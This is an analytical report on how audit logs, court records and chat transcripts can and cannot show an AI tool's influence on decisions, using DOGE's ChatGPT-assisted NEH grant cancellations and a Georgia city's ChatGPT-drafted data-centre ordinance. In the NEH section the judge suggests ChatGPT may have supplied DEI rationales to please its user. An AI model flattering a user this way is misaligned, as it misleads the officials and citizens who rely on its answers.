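# What audit trails of AI-assisted decisions can and cannot reveal about influence

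## What an audit trail records and what influence means

An audit trail is a stored record of who used a system, when, with what inputs and outputs, and what happened next. Organisations whose staff use artificial intelligence (AI) tools often keep such trails, sometimes because a law requires it. When somebody later disputes a decision, a court, auditor, regulator or journalist may consult the trail to find out how much the AI influenced it.

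This report concerns decisions that a person signs. For example, a benefits officer might refuse a claim after looking at a computer system's analysis of the file. *Automated decision making* (2025), from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, lists several ways a system can be involved in an official decision. It may recommend a result, comment on the law or policy, write a summary or preliminary assessment, help find the facts by matching data, or make the decision itself.

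Influence is the difference the AI made to the decision, its reasons, its wording or the options the person considered. An audit trail records what an officer did with the AI's output on the screen. It cannot record what the same officer would have done with the same file and no output, or a different output, because that never happened. Counterfactual influence is the difference between that hypothetical decision and the real one, so no logging system can capture it.

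### What the log holds

Microsoft's audit log for Copilot, its AI assistant, is an example of a commercial trail. According to the main fields Microsoft publishes, a record shows who used Copilot, when, and in which program, such as Word or Excel. It can also include the model's name and version and the files Copilot opened to compose its answer. Each message has an identifying number and a flag that marks it as a prompt or a response. The listed fields do not include the text of the messages, so someone who obtains only the audit log may be able to show that a conversation took place but not what was said. Microsoft directs users of its 365 Copilot to a separate tool, Data Security Posture Management for AI, for the text. Microsoft says that Security Copilot, its assistant for cybersecurity teams, also keeps activity data separate from prompts and responses.

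Governments ask for more from their own systems. Canadian federal institutions fill in a questionnaire about each automated decision system. Its current questions on audit trails, listed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), cover whether the trail will record every recommendation the system makes, the exact version of the system behind each decision, and the authorised decision-maker. They also cover whether there is a process for logging overrides, meaning final decisions that depart from the AI's recommendation. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page places audit trails under procedural fairness, next to reasons and recourse. In Australia, the checklist in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025) covers who created a document, who modified it, who made the final decision and, for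 confidential matters, who viewed it, each with a time and date.

An organisation that did all this would have a record of the user, the time, the model version, the input, the output, the action and the sign-off. It would still lack the officer's baseline judgement, meaning what the officer decided, or would have decided, before seeing the AI's output. The Ombudsman comes closest to asking for this by telling agencies to record the decision-maker's reasoning on matters of discretion, but reasoning that an officer enters after seeing the recommendation does not provide a baseline.

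The organisation would not know what the officer read, either. In the files field of Copilot's log, "read" means that the software opened a document. Officers can also consult other tools. Microsoft logs other companies' AI applications only if a customer turns on the logging and pays for it, and it keeps those records for 180 days. A chat through a private account on an officer's own phone would normally leave nothing in the employer's log.

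*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), by Cobbe, Lee and Singh, argues for a wider record, with information suited to each stage of an automated process, from commissioning the system to investigating its results. Such records would help a reviewer judge the system but would reveal little about what an officer was thinking when making a particular decision. The paper also acknowledges that even well-chosen information remains open to interpretation and dispute.

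### Five questions

A reviewer can ask five things about a decision of this kind:

1. Did anyone use AI in making it?
2. What went in, and what came out?
3. Did the decision-maker see the output?
4. Does the decision match the output?
5. Would the decision have differed without it?

An auditor can answer the first question directly from a log entry, and the second as well if the organisation has kept the text. An entry is evidence of use, but a missing entry shows at most that nobody used that particular system. An entry can also be false. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) built four automatic checks for decision records, tried them on invented examples and found that a false record passes all four; only evidence from outside the record can show that its contents are true. Some of the 100 practitioners in a survey Brandes cites described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content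 of records, or falsified them.

A reviewer can sometimes answer the third question from the log. A log of page views shows that a document was open on the officer's screen. If the officer typed a prompt and then asked about a detail of the reply, a reviewer can safely infer that the officer read at least some of it. When a system attaches a risk score to every file automatically, the log may show only that the score was delivered.

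Whether a reviewer can answer the fourth question depends on the kind of output. A reviewer can easily compare a recommendation to refuse with the decision that followed, provided that the decision is in the same log or in one the reviewer can link to it. (The fields that Microsoft lists for Copilot don't include the user's later decision.) A summary of a file or a comment on the law recommends nothing, so the reviewer has no recommendation to compare with the decision.

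The fifth question is the one about influence on the outcome, and no log can answer it alone.

### Two officers, one log line

Suppose two officers in the same benefits office, Ames and Burke, each handle a claim. Each sees a recommendation from the same model version, and both log entries read "AI recommends refusal, officer refuses." Ames had already gone through the bank statements and found savings above the legal limit. She would have refused without the recommendation. Burke had been ready to approve. He thought a large deposit was a one-off gift until the recommendation made him doubt it.

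The AI changed the result in Burke's case but not in Ames's. The first four questions have the same answers for both officers, but the fifth has opposite answers, and neither line contains any information that helps answer it.

More logging of the same sort would not help. The lines could still be identical even if the office added the full prompt, the model's confidence score and a seal against tampering. The agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendation, would not help either, because it would be 100% whether everyone in the office worked like Ames or like Burke.

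Researchers who run experiments on AI advice face the same problem. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such studies and warn that a person who agrees with the AI may simply have held the same view already. In 20 of the 22, participants decided first, then saw the advice and could revise their decision. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure reliance as how often a person goes with the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own view. The measure is undefined when the two match, so it would include Burke's case but not Ames's. A reviewer can't sort cases this way without the person's baseline judgement, which the log doesn't record.

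An override shows that an officer did not copy the recommendation, but it is limited evidence of how carefully anyone thought. Solozobov (2026) proposes a detailed format for decision records in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, but admits that the recorded data cannot distinguish a substantive override from a ceremonial one.

Another idea is replay, which means running the same AI model again on the logged inputs, unchanged or altered, to see what it would have produced. Solozobov observes that many logs hold enough information for replay but too little to judge whether the process was appropriate. Replay also can't establish influence on its own, since it can show what the model would have recommended to Burke if the deposit had been smaller, but not what Burke would have done.

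*Brain API* (2026) describes a control system for fully automated decisions by software agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions. It compares the system's decision record with an ordinary log from a checker that admits or rejects one proposal at a time. The ordinary log held answers to two of six questions that an auditor might ask, and the fuller record held answers to all six. The researchers could re-derive the choice in 10 out of 10 decisions from the fuller record alone, because the system followed a stated rule of taking the highest-ranked option that complies with policy, whereas Burke has no such rule on file.

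So the evidence has to come from somewhere else. A dated note written before the recommendation appeared would considerably strengthen Burke's case. Experimenters can compute a weight of advice by dividing the change from a person's first estimate to their final one by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. With the right data, statisticians can estimate a probability of necessity, which is the chance that officials who saw the output and followed it would have decided differently without it.

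### But-for causes and overdetermination

The fifth question is close to the usual legal test of factual causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes that test as whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have occurred. Courts apply the test to decisions as well as injuries. In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty* (2020), which concerned employers who act against staff "because of" sex, the U.S. Supreme Court described the test as to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", as quoted in the National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock*. The Court also said that events often have several but-for causes. Burke's refusal depended as much on the odd deposit as on the recommendation, so the AI can be a but-for cause without being the only cause or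 the main one.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Burrage v. United States* (2014) shows how investigators can identify what went into an outcome without being able to say whether a particular factor was necessary for it. Joshua Banka died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. A toxicologist identified the drugs in Banka's body, much as a log lists what went into a decision. Neither the toxicologist nor the medical examiner could say whether Banka would have lived without the heroin, though the examiner thought death would have been much less likely. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and Burrage received a 20-year sentence. The Supreme Court reversed because the statute covered deaths that "result from" a drug, which required but-for causation, and proof that the heroin contributed did not meet that standard.

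The Court illustrated this with a baseball game. If the first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1–0, the victory resulted from the home run, but if the team wins 5–2, nobody would say that. An AI recommendation in a thick file could have changed the outcome or made no difference to it, and its log entry would look the same in both cases.

*Burrage* left aside cases of overdetermination, in which two factors would each have been enough for the same outcome. In the textbook example, two separate fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire is a but-for cause, because the house would have burned without it, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither burned the house. Courts in the English-speaking world reject that conclusion and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold both wrongdoers liable where each of two wrongful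 acts would have been enough.

Such cases arise easily in offices. A third officer, Cole, might have no view of her own about a claim. The AI recommends refusal, and so does a senior colleague's note in the file. Cole would follow either one alone, so removing just one would not change her decision. The answer to the fifth question is therefore no, but it would be wrong to infer that the AI played no part.

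### Reliance

Reliance is a person's use of AI output as a ground for the decision, whether or not it changed the result. Cole relied on the recommendation. Ames would also have relied on it if, on a busier day, she had skipped the bank statements and refused the claim because the system recommended refusal. The savings were over the limit, so examining the claim properly would have led her to the same refusal, and the AI would again have had no influence on the outcome. A tribunal might still care a great deal, because nobody in the office would have examined the claim.

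Influence can also occur without reliance. If an AI tool sorts the queue and puts a claim at the end of the day, when Burke is tired and hasty, the sorting may change the result even though Burke never treats it as a reason for the decision.

Researchers do not all use "reliance" in this sense. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), on how people choose among AI advisers, distinguishes trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. Guo and colleagues propose a narrower measure that leaves out every case in which the person and the AI agree. If an expert witness testifies that officials "relied" on a system in 80% of cases, it would help the court to ask what the expert counted as reliance.

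### Influence on the rest of the decision

Even where the outcome would have been the same without the AI, the AI may have changed things that matter to the claimant. Ames, for example, refused the claim because of the savings. If the letter instead gives a reason that the AI supplied, such as an undeclared job, the claimant will spend the appeal contesting a reason that Ames never had. A log captures the AI's influence on wording best, because a reviewer who has both the AI's draft and the final letter can compare them line by line.

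The AI's effect on an officer's confidence is harder to detect. Without the AI, Ames might have phoned the claimant to check one figure, but the recommendation may have made her confident enough not to. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research which found that people can scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. An officer may therefore check least when she agrees with the system.

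An audit trail also leaves out options that never came up. Suppose the system offered "approve" or "refuse" and the law also allowed a part payment. The log would show only the two options offered. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. That would be useful, but the rejected plans are the software's, and no log records the options that Ames would have thought of by herself.

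An office could add a field for officers to record AI influence. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a similar record for public contributions to AI systems, a ledger with "influencedBy" links between people's comments and later changes. The links record what the maintainers claim to have changed in response to comments, and the proposal disclaims causal attribution. A ticked box on Ames's form marked "AI influenced this decision" would likewise be evidence of what she believed or was willing to put down. If she ticked it weeks later, with an appeal pending, the answer might be accurate, but a reader could not tell it from a rationalisation, a difficulty Brandes raises about all late records.

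## Cancelled humanities grants: reconstructing ChatGPT's role in court

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. In early April 2025, two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million, in about three days. Donald Trump had set up DOGE within the Executive Office of the President that January to cut spending. The officials had used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to help draw up the list of grants to cancel. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), a federation of scholarly organisations, sued with two other associations, and the Authors Guild and several writers brought a companion case.

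On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon declared all the cancellations unlawful in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. She held that they penalised grant-holders for viewpoints the administration disliked, that they sorted projects by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics, and that DOGE had no legal power to cancel NEH grants.

By then the court had much of what an auditor would want from an audit trail: the prompt, the input text, ChatGPT's answers, and the lists of grants cancelled and kept. It also had sworn testimony from the man who ran the prompt. It never established how many grants would have survived without ChatGPT, because its ruling did not depend on that number.

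### How DOGE built the list

NEH staff carried out the first review without DOGE or AI. Executive orders of January 2025 had required agencies to end spending on "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and on "gender ideology". The staff reviewed every grant awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office, and rated its connection with these subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A". Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, testified that the aim was to find candidates for cancellation.

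The DOGE officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met NEH's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, run a grant programme or reviewed a humanities project. Fox had already begun searching grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay". He had sorted the results under headings such as "Craziest Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet of 1,295 "Biden Grants" with about $322 million unspent, which he thought the government could presumably take back.

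NEH sent its staff ratings the next day, and Fox then turned to the grants that staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one and the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in fewer than 120 characters. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the prompt also banned the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". Fox may have meant to paste the answers into a table as stand-alone reasons, which would explain the ban. ChatGPT did not always follow the instructions. Its answer about a history of plastics in American cities, which McMahon quotes, opens with "This description" and runs to nearly 180 characters.

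Fox did not define DEI, and "relate at all" is a low bar. ChatGPT classified a plan to digitise old Boston Pops radio concerts as related to DEI, with the explanation that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity. It gave the same classification to the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and to an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome.

Fox merged these answers with the staff ratings into one spreadsheet of 1,057 grants. Every row had a "Yes" in the DEI column and an entry under "DEI Rationale". If staff had flagged the grant, the entry recorded that NEH had identified DEI involvement, and otherwise it was ChatGPT's sentence, copied word for word. Fox and Cavanaugh then turned to the remaining Biden-era grants, which they presumed wasteful unless they suited the new administration's priorities. They let McDonald and his colleague Adam Wolfson propose a few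 to keep.

McDonald read the rationales, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written them. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the job. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the stated rationale showed no DEI component there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding", but conceded that "it's your decision". ChatGPT's answers did influence McDonald, though probably not as Fox wanted, because the weak ones gave him grounds to object. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice, and Fox sent the cancellation letters under McDonald's name.

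### How the evidence came out

The people who lost their grants could not have learned any of this from the letters, which used boilerplate wording about the agency's priorities and the President's agenda and did not mention ChatGPT or even DEI.

A rule of US administrative law helped more. When someone challenges a federal agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act, the court usually decides the case on the papers behind the action, without a trial. The agency compiles those papers and must supply the "whole record", which courts define as "all documents and materials directly or indirectly considered by agency decisionmakers". The court judges the action on the reasons the agency gave at the time, and the agency's lawyers may not supply better ones later.

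The word "indirectly" matters for AI-assisted decisions because the official who signs one may never have opened the AI tool, as McDonald had not. If the tool's output shaped the list the official was given, that output belongs in the record.

The government first produced 27 documents, all from NEH. They did not show how the grants had been selected, who had applied the criteria, or that keyword searches and AI had played any part. McMahon had already frozen the cancellations with a preliminary injunction because she thought the plaintiffs were likely to win on free speech. But she had found that they had not shown the same likelihood for their claim that DOGE acted without authority.

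On 18 December 2025 McMahon ruled that the 27 documents were not the whole record, ordered the government to complete it, and allowed the plaintiffs to seek further evidence. About 3,700 more documents followed, including the first material on ChatGPT. McMahon compared the case to *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court refused to accept a contrived official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. She wrote that reviewing a decision without the materials that actually informed it would be an "empty ritual". In January 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath. With this evidence before her, McMahon decided the claim about DOGE's authority in the plaintiffs' favour.

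The judge never decided the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear them. The act's rule on records helped to bring out the evidence, but she based her judgment on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority. Someone suing a private insurer or employer could not use that rule and would depend on ordinary pre-trial disclosure.

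All three men had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages were lost. ACLS asked the court to penalise the government for this. McMahon refused because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to hide evidence. Fox testified that the real work went through email and office phones. If he and Cavanaugh did discuss ChatGPT's answers on Signal, no reviewer will be able to read what they said.

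### Documents and witnesses

The most important document was Fox's own working spreadsheet, which contained the descriptions of 1,162 grants, the prompt and ChatGPT's answers. It proves what Fox asked and how ChatGPT responded. It also proves that the answers were copied into the merged spreadsheet, because the sentences in the two are identical. When the lawyers showed McDonald both spreadsheets, he agreed that Fox appeared to have copied the results across.

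A working spreadsheet records less than a system log. McMahon's opinion doesn't give the model version or the time of any answer, and a reviewer would need at least the version to attempt a replay. McMahon thought ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to please him. This is possible, but ChatGPT also answered no for hundreds of grants. A reviewer who knew the version could test her idea by running the same descriptions through the same model with a more neutral question, but nobody in the case appears to have done so.

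One comparison in the opinion is similar to replaying the model with an altered input. ChatGPT answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, because it would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature, because it "focuses on veterans". A reviewer can learn something from this pair about how the model responded to a mention of ethnicity, but nothing about Fox.

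The court relied on testimony to learn what the people involved were thinking. Fox said he used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI, and admitted he did not know how it understood the term. Cavanaugh said they had not looked at the applications, only at the descriptions in the spreadsheet. He also said a grant related to DEI could not go on the "keep" list, which is the most useful fact for working out what effect a "Yes" had.

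Neither the documents nor the testimony was reliable alone. The letters ended with "/s/ Michael McDonald", so an auditor checking for a sign-off would have found one, but it took testimony to establish that McDonald had not typed it. On 31 March Fox emailed McDonald that he was getting "pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh admitted under oath that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but McMahon did not believe him, largely because McDonald had told Fox by email that the decision was DOGE's.

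Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", which implies that he exercised some judgement of his own afterwards. Neither he nor the government could name one grant that he had spared after reading the rationale and disagreeing with it, so he may never have overridden ChatGPT.

The lawyers also asked Fox whether he agreed with particular ChatGPT answers. One concerned a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which white attackers killed Black citizens in Louisiana. ChatGPT's answer was yes, on the grounds that the event affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed and explained, "It's focused on a singular race." Taken at face value, this means he would have flagged the film without ChatGPT, but he said it ten months later, as a defendant, about an answer he had already adopted.

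Fox's keyword list is better evidence of his baseline judgement, because he started it before he had the staff ratings he used to decide which grants to put to ChatGPT. He says he discarded the list and did not use it to choose grants, but even so it shows what he objected to beforehand. It included "BIPOC (Black, Indigenous, People of Color)" and "Social Justice", so a film about an anti-Black massacre was probably at risk before he consulted ChatGPT. None of his terms seems to apply to the Boston Pops grant.

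### Would the grants have gone anyway?

The cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 Biden-era grants survived. Because officials cancelled 97% of the grants, the cancellation of a grant that ChatGPT had marked "Yes" is weak evidence that ChatGPT influenced the decision.

A reviewer can learn more by sorting the grants by staff rating, ChatGPT's answer and outcome. The American Council of Learned Societies says that either staff or ChatGPT had flagged 1,057 grants, and that ChatGPT added roughly 440. Those 440 must be part of the 1,057, because otherwise the flagged grants would outnumber the cancellations. The other figures in this table come from subtraction, so they are all approximate.

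| NEH staff rating | ChatGPT's answer | Cancelled | Kept | Could the answer have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | Yes, no or not asked | 620 | 0 | Hardly, because Fox marked these as DEI on the staff's rating |
| N/A | Yes | 440 | 0 | Yes, by ruling out a place on the "keep" list |
| N/A | No | 420 | 40 | It left the grant eligible to be kept, but few were |

If Cavanaugh's account of the "keep" list is right, a "Yes" made the 440 grants in the middle row ineligible for rescue. In the bottom row, where grants were still eligible, DOGE spared about 40 out of 460, or 9%. If DOGE had rescued the 440 at the same rate, about 40 would have survived and about 400 would have been cancelled anyway. On this rough estimate, the probability of necessity for the middle row is around one in eleven.

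That figure could easily be wrong, for two reasons. The first is that the rows contain different kinds of grant. The "keep" list consisted largely of archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. A study of Black civil rights would have had much less than a 9% chance of being kept, whatever ChatGPT said, while the Boston Pops tapes might have had a better chance than that.

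The second is that the whole process might have gone differently without ChatGPT. Fox received the staff ratings on 13 March and sent NEH a merged list on 16 March, which would have left a person little time to read more than a thousand descriptions. Without the tool, he might have stopped at the 620 or so grants that staff had flagged, which would mean ChatGPT made a difference to hundreds of grants. But he and Cavanaugh might instead have gone straight to cancelling nearly every grant from the Biden years, and in that case ChatGPT made almost no difference.

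The dated evidence favours the second possibility. Cavanaugh sent his list of 1,295 "Biden Grants", with the remark about clawing back the money, before NEH had handed over the ratings. McDonald testified that he understood the aim to be "a clean slate", as far as possible. DOGE eventually cancelled about 420 grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. If the officials were going to cancel unflagged grants anyway, most of the 440 grants resemble the house in the two-fires example, because a second cause was already on its way.

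ACLS (2026) has published an index of the exhibits that includes the staff ratings, ChatGPT's answers, the merged list, the "keep" list and the list of terminated grants. Matching these records grant by grant would replace the subtraction with a direct count. It would also test Cavanaugh's testimony, which a single "Yes" among the surviving grants would contradict.

The matching might also explain a discrepancy. Fox put 1,162 descriptions to ChatGPT, but the two "N/A" rows add up to only about 900 grants. He may also have asked about some grants that staff had already rated. If so, the file contains two separate judgements of those grants, and a reviewer could measure how often ChatGPT and NEH's staff agreed. Even a complete table would only narrow the search to particular grants. To say that one of them would have survived, a reviewer would still have to argue from how DOGE treated similar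 grants.

### The government's "chosen instrument"

The government's lawyers tried to play down ChatGPT's role, saying that Fox had used it only to bring out context in the grant descriptions and to inform the rationale. McMahon read this as an argument that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing and not the government's. These two claims are hard to reconcile. If ChatGPT only supplied context, then people classified the grants, and the government is responsible for what they did. Blaming ChatGPT for the discrimination implies that it classified the grants itself, which is much more than supplying context.

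McMahon compared the argument to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." She wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She also noted that lawyers who file briefs with citations invented by an AI tool cannot escape punishment by blaming the software. On the discrimination claim, she stated a general rule that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, those classifications are its own.

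This rule assigns responsibility without measuring influence. The plaintiffs win whether ChatGPT's answers decided the fate of all 440 grants or Fox would have cancelled every one based on his own view of DEI. In both cases, the government cancelled the grants using the same unconstitutional test, even though it relied on ChatGPT to apply the test only in the first.

It also did not matter whether the labels were accurate. The government had argued that the court could not treat the grant-holders as a single class because it would have to examine whether each grant really concerned DEI. McMahon answered that the relevant fact was that "someone – DOGE, ChatGPT, or DOGE using ChatGPT" had attached the label, since the label marked the grant for cancellation.

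Her reasoning does depend on the officials having adopted ChatGPT's answers, however, and the facts on that point were unusually clear. She found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed any rationale. The case would be harder if an official had read each answer, checked it against the application and rejected a fair number. A court would then have to decide which answers the official had adopted, and a log may not show how far he relied on them.

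The ruling comes from a district court, so other courts are free to disagree. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records that ACLS had already appealed once, in August 2025, against an earlier order dismissing some of its claims. If the government challenged the 2026 judgment, its most obvious argument would be about jurisdiction. It maintains that disputes over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court for money claims against the United States, and McMahon takes nearly twenty pages to explain why these do not. A higher court that agreed with the government might never consider ChatGPT's role.

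### The same-decision test

American courts sometimes have to decide what an official would have done without an improper reason. The leading case is *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Fred Doyle, an untenured teacher in Ohio, called a radio station about his school's memo on how teachers should dress. He had also made obscene gestures at students. The school board cited both incidents when it declined to renew his contract, but only the call was protected speech.

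The lower courts ruled for Doyle because the call had played a substantial part in the decision. The Supreme Court thought this went too far, because a teacher whom the board would have dropped anyway could then keep his job by having made a protected call. Under its test, the employee must first show that protected conduct was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The employer can still win by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it would have made the same decision without that factor. The school board later proved this, and Doyle lost.

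The burden of proof matters most when the record doesn't show what caused the outcome. In *Burrage*, the prosecution had the burden and lost because the heroin's role was uncertain. Under *Mt. Healthy*, the same uncertainty would count against the official who acted on the improper reason.

McMahon's opinion does not cite *Mt. Healthy*, and the defence would have been a poor fit. The government never claimed that it had cancelled these grants for lack of merit. The best evidence that the 440 grants would have been cancelled anyway is the sweeping cancellation of Biden-era awards, and McMahon held that cancelling grants for their association with the previous administration was itself unconstitutional. The government cannot defend a decision made for one unlawful reason by showing that it would have made the same decision for another. The defence also could not have cured DOGE's lack of authority.

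The *Mt. Healthy* test also differs from a test of ChatGPT's influence in what it removes. A court applying it asks what would have happened without the improper reason, which here means if DOGE had not held DEI against a grant. To assess ChatGPT's influence, the court would have to ask what DOGE would have done with the same hostility to DEI but without the software. These questions can have different answers in the NEH case, because the officials already had the improper reason and used ChatGPT to apply it.

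If the tool itself introduced the improper reason, asking whether that reason changed the decision would also mean asking whether the tool did. For example, a benefits officer with no interest in anyone's ethnicity might follow a risk score that, unknown to her, rises for certain surnames. The question would then be what she would have decided without that part of the score. If a court applied *Mt. Healthy*, her agency would have to prove that she would have made the same decision.

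## A city manager's ChatGPT history and the rules on keeping such records

The evidence about ChatGPT's role in the NEH cancellations came out because a judge ordered the government to produce it. Journalists can't order this, so they depend on public-records laws, which let anyone ask a government body for many of its documents. In autumn 2026, the reporter Steven Hsieh used these laws for Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). He sent more than 150 requests to more than 120 local governments in the United States, asking for transcripts of chatbot sessions in which officials had worked on laws. Some governments refused, citing legal privileges, and many were still searching when the article appeared on 25 November. A handful sent screenshots of a few chats.

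Lee Spell is the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, which has about 20,000 residents, and has run its administration since 2014. He exported and shared the full history of his free ChatGPT account, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Unlike Microsoft's audit log for Copilot, the export includes the text of the user's prompts and the chatbot's replies. An official this open may not be typical, so Kingsland is a poor guide to how often officials write laws with ChatGPT, but it shows what a reviewer can learn from a long, detailed transcript.

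### One ordinance

In late 2025 Spell "started hearing some chatter" about a possible data centre in Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He found regulations that planners had proposed in DeKalb County, which includes about a tenth of Atlanta. On 23 December he gave ChatGPT the prompt "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." It produced a draft in under a minute.

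The city council passed the ordinance 3–0 on 9 March 2026, with one member absent. Before the vote, a member praised it as "really good work" and admitted not knowing who had put it together. Spell had submitted it under his own name. According to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary of Hsieh's article, nobody told the council about ChatGPT before its votes.

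In May, News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reported that the city had proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. The city had also pulled from its agenda two proposals, covering about 680 acres, for an industrial park that might include data centres. In a public notice, the city said staff had found "more work needs to be done", including on how the ordinance fitted its zoning rules. Spell apologised in the same notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight", which Wilkins (2026), in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*, describes as a failure to hold a public hearing that Georgia law requires. The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026).

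### Tracing the wording

To find out where the ordinance's language came from, a reviewer can compare the DeKalb regulations, ChatGPT's draft and the version the council adopted, checking which of the three contain each passage.

| In DeKalb's text | In ChatGPT's draft | In the adopted ordinance | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | DeKalb's planners wrote it and ChatGPT kept it |
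| No | Yes | Yes | ChatGPT added it, unless Spell's prompt supplied it |
| No | No | Yes | A person added it, or a later AI session did |
| Yes | No | Yes | Somebody went back to DeKalb's text |
| Yes or no | Yes | No | Somebody cut it after reading the draft, or a later AI session dropped it |

The reviewer needs every session in which Spell worked on the ordinance. A sentence missing from ChatGPT's first draft may come from a later one, and a reviewer who has only the first draft could wrongly credit that sentence to a person.

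Hsieh concluded that ChatGPT had written and edited most of the document, including the preamble, the standards for water and noise, and the rules for testing generators. But many of the ideas seem to be older than the draft. Kingsland's ordinance sorts data centres into "minor" facilities, "major" ones and "campuses", and the proposal that DeKalb County (2025) published in November uses the same three classes. Kingsland required major centres to stand 500 feet from residential zones. DeKalb's draft also had a 500-foot buffer until a later version raised it to 750, as WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* reports. If the text Spell used contained the three classes and the 500-foot buffer, DeKalb's planners influenced these parts of the policy more than ChatGPT did, even where ChatGPT wrote the sentences.

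DeKalb revised its proposal several times, so it also matters which version Spell used. The draft that DeKalb County (2025) prepared in July did not define a "closed loop system", one that keeps reusing its initial load of water, but by 2 December DeKalb County (2025) had added a definition. Kingsland's ordinance requires closed-loop cooling. That requirement probably came from DeKalb if Spell used the December version, but ChatGPT may have added it if he used an earlier one.

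A shared phrase like "Be it ordained" is no evidence of copying, because it appears in so many American ordinances. Shared mistakes are much better evidence, because two writers rarely make the same odd mistake independently. Downing reports that Kingsland's ordinance names a zoning district the city apparently does not have. ChatGPT probably carried the name over from DeKalb if DeKalb has such a district, and probably invented it if not. Either way, someone who knew Kingsland's zoning map is unlikely to have written it.

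### The decision to regulate and the council's votes

The comparison can establish who wrote the ordinance's language, but it reveals much less about why Kingsland had an ordinance at all. Spell says he wanted one before he opened ChatGPT. He had already found DeKalb's text, and he asked ChatGPT for an ordinance without asking whether the city needed one. This is fairly good evidence that he already thought the city should regulate data centres.

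ChatGPT may still have affected when it did so. Spell often does work that a larger city would give to an in-house lawyer or a grant writer. Without a free draft in under a minute, he might have adapted DeKalb's text by hand that week, hired a lawyer, or put the job off until a developer applied, and the transcript can't show which.

It is also hard to tell what other options Spell considered. DeKalb had stopped taking applications for data-centre construction in July 2025 while its commissioners argued over the rules. Kingsland could have done the same in December, and its staff proposed something similar in May. A prompt that begins "Rewrite this" is no evidence that Spell had considered a pause and rejected it, or that ChatGPT led him to stop considering one.

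The council members did not know that the chat existed, so ChatGPT could influence their votes only through the ordinance's text. That influence depends on how the text differed from the ordinance they would otherwise have considered, perhaps a rougher adaptation of DeKalb's rules. The compliment suggests that one member liked the drafting, but a member can admire a law's drafting and still vote for it because the city needs one. Emails among the members, or interviews with them, would be better evidence of their reasons than anything in Spell's account.

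DeKalb's own commission voted the regulations down in June 2026, nearly a year after it began discussing them. Related texts thus passed in one place and failed in another. This is only weak evidence that local politics mattered more than the wording, because DeKalb's version had changed by the time of the vote and the two places are very different.

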